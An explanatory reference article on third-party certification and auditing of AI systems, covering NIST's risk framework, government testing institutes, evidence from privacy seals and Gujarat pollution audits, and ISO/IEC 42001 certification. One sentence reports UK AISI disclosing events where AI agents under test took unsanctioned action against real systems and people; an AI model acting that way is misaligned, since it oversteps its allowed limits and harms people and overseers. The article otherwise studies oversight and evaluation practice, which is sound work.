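# Third-party certification of AI systems and its alignment with government evaluation frameworks

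## What certification is, and what it means to match a government framework

In third-party certification of artificial intelligence (AI), an independent body examines an AI product, or the organisation that makes or uses it, and formally states that it meets a written standard. Private certifiers have long examined radio transmitters, workplace equipment and factories' quality controls. Certification of AI is newer, and unlike those who test radio transmitters, AI certifiers still have no settled view of what a good system must do.

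In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, auditors and companies attributed much of the difficulty in certifying AI to a lack of clear objectives. Early AI standards described how a company should make decisions about AI, but not whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or simply profit. The group argued that only governments have the legitimacy to settle that question. Until they do, certifiers will not know what to look for and buyers will not be able to compare certificates.

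Many private certifiers build on criteria that public bodies have already published. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggested this approach in *Market Development* (2024), which names the frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, as a possible basis. NTIA also passed on a warning that new certificates struggle to gain legitimacy. A certifier can use a government's text without asking, but using it does not imply the government's approval.

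### Who checks whom

Suppose a company sells an airline an AI agent that answers passengers' messages, looks up bookings and issues refunds. The airline wants to know whether the agent will leak personal data or pay out money it should not.

An evaluation tests what the agent does. For example, someone runs it through five hundred scripted conversations, including some that try to talk it into a false refund, and counts the failures. The standard vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, whose *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. This definition does not include deciding whether the result is acceptable. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018), a primer Carnahan and Phelps wrote for NIST, explains that a test can support a formal statement of conformity but does not include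 one. Someone must set a limit before a two percent failure rate can count as a pass or a fail.

An audit starts from the limit. The auditor gathers evidence and judges objectively how far the agent, or the company, meets stated requirements, which ISO/IEC say must exist before the audit begins. Here the auditor might read the test reports, check that the cap on refunds is active in the live system, and find out who receives an alert when the agent misbehaves. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) says an audit should at least be able to validate a company's claims about its system's performance and limits, and about its governance controls. NTIA wanted replicable, standardised and transparent methods for wider claims of trustworthiness. Organisations that sent NTIA comments disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on the criteria. Some feared "audit-washing",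 a term coined by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system.

A third party may then certify the agent, which means that it reviews the evidence, decides whether the agent meets the standard, and formally attests that it does. When the seller makes the same statement about its own agent, ISO/IEC call it a declaration, though it is more commonly called self-certification. Every certificate has a scope. The certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and may also repeat its checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance. This matters for software because if the seller swaps the underlying model in June, a certificate from March describes an agent that the airline no longer uses. A statement of conformity does not by itself give the airline any contractual or legal guarantee.

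Accreditation is one step further from the product. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines the certifier or testing laboratory and attests to its competence, its impartiality and the consistency of its work. It does not certify the airline's agent. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, and accreditors from different countries review one another. ISO/IEC list government, public authorities, contracts, market acceptance and the owners of certification schemes as possible sources of an accreditor's authority, so accreditation alone does not mean that a government backs the certifier.

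Formal recognition is an act of government that gives a certifier or its certificates official standing, which accreditation may not do. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognises private laboratories that certify products for use in workplaces. It requires them to comply with two ISO/IEC standards and its own policies, and it continues to audit them after recognition. The Federal Communications Commission similarly approves private certifiers for radio transmitters. They issue the certificates, re-check samples taken from suppliers or the market, and report to the commission every year. In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018), Carnahan and Phelps encourage agencies to use existing private schemes where they can, partly to spare companies duplicate costs, but they treat oversight of the scheme as an element every such programme needs.

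### First, second and third parties

Three kinds of tester can run the same five hundred conversations. If the seller's engineers run them, the work is first-party assessment. ISO/IEC specify that it is still first-party if an outside consultant does the work under the seller's control, which sales material can easily obscure. If the airline runs the test before it buys, the assessment is second-party, because the airline has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also count government purchasing offices and regulators as second parties, because they represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the seller and has no user's interest in the agent.

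In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A certifier paid by the seller can therefore count as independent even if its impartiality is in doubt.

Carnahan and Phelps consider a seller's own declaration suitable where the risks of a faulty product are low, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can take the product off the market. An agent that only recites baggage rules fits that description fairly well, and better than one that moves money. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) suggests certification by an accredited body where non-compliance carries high risks, where the parties trade heavily across borders, or where users want more confidence.

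### Certificates for a product, a management system and a person

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers the agent. A management-system certificate covers how the seller runs its business, including its policies, division of responsibilities and reviews. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, applies to this type. A personnel certificate covers the skills of an individual, such as an engineer or auditor who has passed an examination. Accreditors examine the bodies that issue each type of certificate against a separate standard.

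| Body | What it examines in the airline example | Standard for the body itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | The agent's behaviour in tests | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certifier | The agent, against a product standard | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certifier | The seller's policies and procedures | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Certifier of persons | The skills of individual staff | ISO/IEC 17024 |
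| Accreditation body | The laboratory or the certifier | ISO/IEC 17011 |

A company with a well-run management system can still ship a bad agent, and the airline that sees only a logo on a web page may not know whether the certifier examined the management system or the agent. Even a product certificate can omit the risk that matters to the buyer. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord does not cover the heating element. An AI standard that covers data leaks but not unauthorised payments leaves the airline with the same problem.

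### The public frameworks

American certifiers can most readily borrow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the framework's four central functions. *Govern* covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. *Map* establishes the context: what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm. *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks found, and *manage* covers responding to them. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, each describing an outcome that the organisation should reach. Govern has six categories and nineteen subcategories, and map has five categories and eighteen subcategories. For the airline's agent, map 3.5 would call for a defined and documented process of human oversight, and measure 2.7 for an evaluation of security and resilience.

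NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist, and users may pick the parts that suit them. The framework sets no pass mark. Under measure 2.6 an organisation should show that the remaining safety risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, but under map 1.5 it sets that tolerance itself, so two sellers with very different ideas of an acceptable failure can both follow the framework. Outside checking is also optional, because measure 1.3 provides for regular assessments by internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A private standard that follows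 version 1.0 line by line, including the category on workforce diversity, may soon match a version that NIST has replaced.

Government institutes, by contrast, test models. The American one, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST announced the institute's first testing agreements, with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Commerce Department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, SSTI reported, adjusted its priorities so it could serve as industry's main government contact for testing. In May 2026 NIST announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for CAISI to evaluate models before release.

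The name has since changed again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were not yet following the order. CAISI's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the older abbreviation still appears there and is more convenient. The risk framework has kept its name on NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI's listed tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list does not include certifying products or approving private certifiers.

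Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests advanced models. Its tests go well beyond reviewing paperwork. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

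The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires providers of the systems it classes as high-risk to complete a conformity assessment before sale, in some cases through a notified body. Providers can gain a presumption of conformity by following designated standards. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for models that carry systemic risk. Such binding duties are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that none outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Only 22 percent of the provisions they collected are in binding law, and almost every public evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings. A certifier that matches a public framework is therefore often matching voluntary guidance.

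### Four levels of match

Certifiers who claim to match one of these frameworks may mean very different things. No standards body grades such claims. The four levels below are this reference's own, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

At the lowest level, the private method shares the vocabulary of the public one. The certifier of the airline's agent arranges its questions under govern, map, measure and manage and uses NIST's terms for risk, which anyone can confirm by reading the two documents. The benefit is modest, since it only helps buyers who already know the framework navigate the certificate.

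The next level is a match of requirements, in which the private standard has a requirement at least as strict as each one in the public framework. The usual evidence is a crosswalk, a table that pairs the clauses of the two. A reader has to check the table for gaps, then read the paired clauses themselves to see whether each private one is as strict as its public counterpart. This level is easy to reach when the public requirements are general. Measure 2.7 of the NIST AI RMF calls for security to be "evaluated and documented". A certifier who insists on quarterly attacks by hired experts satisfies it, but so might one who accepts a short memo after a single afternoon of testing. A complete crosswalk to the NIST AI RMF is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than one to a detailed technical rule would be.

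Matching test procedures means running the same tasks on the same data, with the same scoring and the same access to the system. The NIST AI RMF gives a private laboratory almost no procedures to copy. Under Measure 2.1, organisations should document their test sets, metrics and tools, but they choose the tests themselves. The government institutes do have procedures, but CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons has little to do with wrongful refunds, and only its cybersecurity work comes close to the airline's concerns. Access to the test material can also be an obstacle. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas with exclusive data. A private laboratory without those data could copy the format, but it would be running a different test.

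At the highest level of matching, the private and public testers examine the same version of the same system and reach the same finding. Identical procedures do not guarantee this, because laboratories differ in skill and care, which is one reason to accredit them. Proving agreement requires both testers to test many of the same systems, including some that fail. Suppose a government institute and a private laboratory each pass 90 of 100 agents, and their verdicts are statistically independent. By chance alone, they will both pass about 81 agents and both fail about one, so an 82 percent agreement rate would not show that the laboratory's tests match the institute's. The airline needs to know whether the private laboratory catches the agents that the institute would fail.

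### "Aligned with", "accredited for" and "recognised by"

Marketing often conflates three claims. One, "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", is about the content of a method. It can refer to any of the four levels, but without further evidence it is safest to assume the lowest. Anyone can make this claim without NIST's permission, and usually the certifier makes it about its own method. In ISO/IEC's terms, that is a first-party declaration, even when the certificate being advertised is a third-party one.

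Describing a certifier as "accredited for" a task is a claim about its competence, and the claim is incomplete without the accreditor's name and the scope of the accreditation. For example, accreditation to audit information-security systems does not cover testing whether an AI agent resists manipulation.

"Recognised by" should refer to a government act like OSHA's recognition of laboratories, with published conditions and continuing oversight. Taking part in a NIST workshop or signing a voluntary research agreement with CAISI does not count as recognition. A firm accredited for information-security audits might also sell an AI certificate modelled on NIST's framework. It can truthfully mention its accreditation and NIST together in its brochure, even though the accreditor has never examined the AI certificate and NIST has examined neither the certificate nor the firm.

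## Privacy seals and pollution audits: evidence on private checking from outside AI

An airline can seldom tell from a certifier's brochure whether the certificates are accurate. It would need independent measurements of the same products. Researchers have obtained such measurements for two older kinds of private checking, privacy seals on websites and pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In both markets, companies paid the people who checked them, and a favourable verdict was a poor guide for outsiders. In Gujarat, the reports became much more accurate after the researchers changed how auditors got their work and their pay.

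### The TRUSTe seal

From 1997, the certifier TRUSTe offered a seal that websites could display if they met its privacy requirements. Visitors cannot see what a site does with their email address. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, calls a statement that consumers cannot check a "credence claim" and considers seals especially persuasive for such claims. A seller's promise that its AI agent will not leak personal data is also a credence claim.

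Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine, with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the web's most popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, entered a single-use email address in each web form, and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

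| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Nearly 95 percent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal passed, so most were safe to visit, but sites without the seal were even more likely to be safe. This difference held when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type.

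Edelman derived a simple test of whether a seal is informative. Write *t* for "the site is trustworthy" and *s* for "the site has the seal". By Bayes' rule,

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)].

The seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In Edelman's data, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones.

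The explanation is adverse selection, the tendency of a market to draw in the participants with the most to hide. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year. With a check that light, the seal costs an honest site and a dishonest one about the same. But a site that people already trust gains little from it, while one that plans to send its visitors junk mail gains visitors who would otherwise have stayed away. A thorough examination would deter or catch the dishonest site, but TRUSTe had little short-run reason to conduct one, because refusing an applicant meant losing the fee. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003 required a member to change anything.

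Edelman suggested that sites may keep paying for such a seal because some visitors are slow to learn that it is worthless. A certifier that starts with reputable members can therefore rely on their reputation for years while worse sites join. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman had no ratings from the early years, so he applied recent ones to the old lists, which assumes that the sites had not changed.

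TRUSTe disputed the study. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on its customer list by mistake. At the rate for sites without the seal, about 23 of the 924 members would be bad, so such errors could explain the gap only if they accounted for 27 of the 50 bad sites and did not also occur among sites without the seal. Edelman also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. When he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, though the effect was smaller.

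TRUSTe had a stronger argument about what its seal covered. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a member could meet every requirement and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replied, in effect, that visitors read the seal more broadly, as a general mark of good conduct.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local chapter of the Better Business Bureau. Its lower rate of bad sites suggests that stricter checks help, but three bad sites are too few to prove it, and the difference was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. The stricter checks also limited growth. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in all, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

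### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

The FTC announced in November 2014 that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe's published requirements included annual recertification for every member. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, TRUSTe failed to conduct the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, kept recertifying members whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. TRUSTe paid $200,000, and the final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015, prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process.

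The FTC's case concerned these repeat checks, not whether the members were trustworthy. The missed reviews cannot explain Edelman's results, since his latest membership list dates from January 2006. The case does show how long a certifier can skip part of its advertised work before anyone outside acts. TRUSTe had some government standing at the time, since the FTC had endorsed private seal programmes in 1999 as an alternative to regulation and had approved TRUSTe's children's privacy programme in 2001 as a "safe harbor" under federal law. The settlement added reporting duties for that programme and required TRUSTe to keep records of it for ten years.

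### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Edelman's study was observational, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

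The state formally recognized the auditors, and its safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and required its members to hold relevant degrees. A team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

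The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 in the treatment group and 240 in the control group, which kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treatment plant, which had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings at the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

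Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants but did not report the results to the regulator. This gave the researchers two sets of readings for the old system. For suspended particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the results per 100 plants were as follows.

| Control plants, particulates | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
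|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 93 | 41 |
| Over the limit | 7 | 59 |

If all seven plants that the auditors failed really were over the limit, the other 52 violators were among the 93 that passed, and 56 percent of the passes were wrong. If some of the seven failures were mistaken, the share is higher. An official who ignored the audits would expect 41 plants in 100 to comply. A pass raises a plant's chance of complying to at most 41 in 93, or 44 percent, so by Edelman's test the audits provided almost no information.

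Particulates were a bad case. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 84.5 percent of readings as within the limits, compared with 55.7 percent in the backchecks. This gap of 28.8 percentage points means that at least about one in three of the auditors' passing readings were actually violations. Duflo and colleagues give a headline figure of 29 percent for false reports, but that is a share of all readings. Someone relying on a pass needs the larger figure, which is a share of passing readings only.

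The auditors' readings also clustered just below the particulate limit. Auditors reported levels between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of control plants, but the backchecks found levels in that range at only 19 percent. If plants had cut pollution just enough to comply, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up readings low enough to pass and high enough not to attract attention.

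### What changed, and which part changed it

In the treatment group, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a violation as compliance, a fall of about 80 percent. Some false reporting remained, as they still placed 39 percent of plants in the band just under the particulate limit, where the backchecks found 14 percent. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once. At treatment plants, where someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked the auditors, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance than at control plants. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot account for that difference.

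The plants also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollutants, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty control plants also contributed to the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the most extreme one percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed because the cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which reserved its severest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for pollution many times over the limit. It used them in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

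Duflo and colleagues randomised the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot divide the credit among its parts. They had too few plants to test each one separately. There is some weaker evidence for two of them:

- *Accuracy pay.* Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began. This supports a separate effect, provided nothing else changed for the treatment plants at that moment.
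- *Backchecks.* Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at a control plant went on to report more accurately at control plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

Only an economic argument supports random assignment and central payment, though it is a good one. If plants can still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor will keep winning work even when a central fund pays the fee. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take the fee, skip the work and accept a bribe, so higher pay without monitoring would probably have achieved little. The trial lasted only two years, so it could not show whether auditors and backcheckers would eventually start to collude.

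Gujarat adopted part of the design permanently. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, with plants paying a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network. India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a piece by two law students in Law and Other Things, criticises the rules for letting a government officer's findings override an auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits.

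### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies can "opinion-shop" for lax auditors and prefer those who produce favourable evaluations. An AI auditor may depend on its client even more than a pollution auditor in Gujarat did, because it often needs the developer's permission to see anything beyond the public product. Several proposals would have someone other than the developer choose or pay AI auditors.

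Adverse selection should also occur in AI certification wherever it is voluntary and easy to obtain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates for AI agents and suggests that they could start a race to the top, as users and other agents choose to deal with certified ones. It also cites Edelman's result as a warning. Such a race depends on a check that is hard for a bad agent to pass. Without one, the seller whose agent sometimes pays out false refunds has the strongest reason to buy the certificate.

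Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy because it requires that companies cannot leave the scheme. Gujarat could order a plant to close if it filed no audit, yet roughly three in ten plants failed to file in each year of the trial. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI company that is assigned a strict auditor can choose another certificate or go without one.

The backchecks depended on everyone in Gujarat agreeing how to collect and measure particulates and how much was too much. That agreement let the researchers treat the college's reading as correct when two readings differed widely. AI assessment often lacks such agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that assessors of advanced models use different threat models, scoring and procedures, and often leave the criteria for passing unwritten. If two assessors disagree about whether a model is dangerous, nobody can tell which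 one misreported. Assessors then can't be given bonuses for accuracy, and bonuses for agreement would encourage them to copy one another. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, see a closer parallel in audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records, where vague criteria allow an auditor to approve almost anything.

Parts of AI testing are more like measuring smoke, because a second laboratory could repeat the airline's five hundred conversations with the same agent and scoring, and a large difference in the failure rate would need explaining. The laboratory would have to confirm that the agent had not changed, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as difficult because companies sometimes swap or update models without telling evaluators. It would also need conversations that the seller had not seen, because an AI company that keeps the test questions can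 train its next model on them. Similarly, plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the backcheckers arrived unannounced.

Even an agreed measure can miss harm. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST's regular tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. An honest laboratory repeating the earlier tests would have confirmed their results and missed the same problem.

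The cleaner water in Gujarat depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's power. A private AI certifier can at most withdraw its certificate, which hurts the seller only if customers notice and care.

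## ISO/IEC 42001: accredited certification of AI management systems

Auditors of AI management systems use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. They examine how a company makes decisions about AI. The company sets most of the limits itself, whereas auditors in Gujarat compared smoke with a legal limit. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark" and lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with certificates.

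### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services built on AI. Top managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation must write criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks against them, and decide how to treat each risk.

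It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, whether used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. The seller of the airline's agent would have to consider passengers whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund, as well as its own losses from false refunds. The seller must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. It must also audit itself, have its top managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

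An annex lists 38 controls in nine groups, including a channel for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, event logs, and a way for outsiders to report harm. No control is compulsory. The company picks the ones it needs to address its risks, may design its own, and must justify every control it includes or leaves out in a *statement of applicability*. It may leave a control out because it judged the control unnecessary in its own risk assessment. A second annex gives detailed guidance on each control, and companies need not explain why they depart from it.

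The control on testing leaves much to the seller, which has to define how it will test the agent and what criteria it will use. The guidance suggests including acceptable error rates but gives no numbers, so the seller may decide that three false refunds in a hundred are tolerable. If the agent misses the target, the guidance advises the seller to reconsider or manage the problem, which may include reconsidering the performance requirement. Under another control, the seller must make sure "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. An auditor could therefore object if the seller shipped an agent that failed the seller's own release criteria, but would have much less basis for objecting to criteria that were lax from the start.

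### From scope to renewal

Certification begins with the company defining in writing the scope of its management system, which may cover only one division or a few products. The standard's requirements then apply only within that scope. For example, a seller could certify the management of its baggage-rules agent and exclude its refund agent.

Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from an American accounting firm, gives a typical timetable. A company seeking certification spends about four months writing documents, collecting evidence and auditing itself. In the fifth month the certifier carries out the *stage 1* audit, reviewing the documents and the system's design. The auditor checks that the main pieces exist, such as the statement of applicability, the impact assessment and the internal audit. In *stage 2*, during months six to eight, the auditor examines the controls and business processes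 themselves. For example, if the seller showed a written procedure for testing refunds at stage 1, the auditor would now want the records of last spring's tests and a conversation with the engineer who approved them.

A failure to meet a requirement is a *nonconformity*. Suppose the seller replaced the agent's underlying model without repeating its risk assessment. It would have to correct the lapse, deal with any consequences, find the cause, look for similar lapses and check that the remedy worked. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, separates major nonconformities, which affect the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, from minor ones. The certifier must verify the remedy for a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for fixing a minor one. People who did not carry out the audit decide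 whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier conducts a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, and a recertification audit must take place before the third year ends. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

A yearly visit is infrequent for a product that can change in an afternoon. A management-system certificate is better suited to such changes than a product certificate in one respect, because the seller must reassess the risks when it replaces the model. However, the auditor will usually learn only afterwards whether the seller did so.

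### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes the standard but does not audit organisations, issue certificates or choose the certifiers. The owners of some private AI standards, by contrast, approve their own assessors. Private firms do the audits under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO (2025) says these additions are needed because AI raises difficulties in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency that call for auditors with specialised knowledge.

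The final draft of 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated earlier that year, forbids a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not perform a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses if the material is generic. It must have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue.

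These rules stop a certifier from assessing its own advice, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the conflict of interest that caused the harm in Gujarat. ISO/IEC 17021-1 itself lists the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

The final draft requires auditors to know AI methods and tools, the relevant law, and the client's line of business and products. The staff who review the reports and decide on certificates need knowledge in the same areas. But the certifier defines how deep that knowledge has to be. A team may also pool its expertise, which is sensible because few people know both machine learning and the client's industry. The draft calculates the length of an audit from the number of people who work on the client's AI, with adjustments, so the initial estimate could be short for a small team with a powerful model.

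An accreditation body then examines the certifier and accredits it for this kind of certificate. It can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria. The German certifier DQS, for example, is accredited for its ISO/IEC 42001 programme by the American accreditor ANAB. In Britain the accreditor is UKAS. According to CEPA, the first certifier it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 was the British Standards Institution (BSI).

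The largest AI companies were certified before the new rules came out. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Its certifier, Schellman, already had ANAB's accreditation and so was subject to outside checks, but no international standard yet specified what an auditor of AI management should know. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the competence criteria are detailed because the certification market is new, and that certifiers now have to comply with them.

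Accreditors that sign an international mutual recognition arrangement treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, a principle UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A buyer in Chicago can therefore rely on a certifier that a British accreditor has examined. Until the end of 2025 there were two such arrangements, one run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers and one run by ILAC for laboratories. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over from both bodies on 1 January 2026. Its arrangement covers what the two earlier ones did (IAF, 2026).

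In practice, certifiers still seek multiple accreditations. BSI advertised that it was the first to hold both British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and it later added accreditation from ANAB, which BSI said would help it support organisations in the United States. The additional accreditations would be a waste of money if one were enough everywhere, so many customers probably trust the accreditor they know.

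Buyers can use CertSearch, a database set up by IAF, to confirm the status of certificates from accredited certifiers without asking the seller. An entry shows that the certificate is genuine and current, but the certificate's scope determines whether it covers the product the buyer wants.

### Reading the crosswalk to the NIST framework

NIST does not issue certificates for its AI RMF, so a company that wants to show an American customer that it follows the framework may offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a crosswalk between the two. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists one that Microsoft supplied. NIST staff check that such submissions describe the AI RMF accurately, but a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other standard or that either text fully covers the other.

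The crosswalk on NIST's site matches each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories to at least one clause from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It does not rate the matches, so strong and weak ones look the same. The last column below comes from comparing the requirements themselves and is not part of the crosswalk.

| AI RMF outcome | Matching entries in the crosswalk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks | Clauses on leadership, AI policy and management review | Full |
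| Measure 2.6: regular safety evaluation, with the system shown to be safe, within the risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Clause on risk assessment; guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs | Partial |
| Govern 1.7: procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely | Guidance on operation and monitoring | Absent |

ISO/IEC 42001 easily matches NIST's Govern 2.3 because both are worded generally. The standard makes top managers answerable for the policy, resources and results, and requires them to review the management system at planned intervals. They can let other managers approve remaining risks, but NIST's wording does not rule that out.

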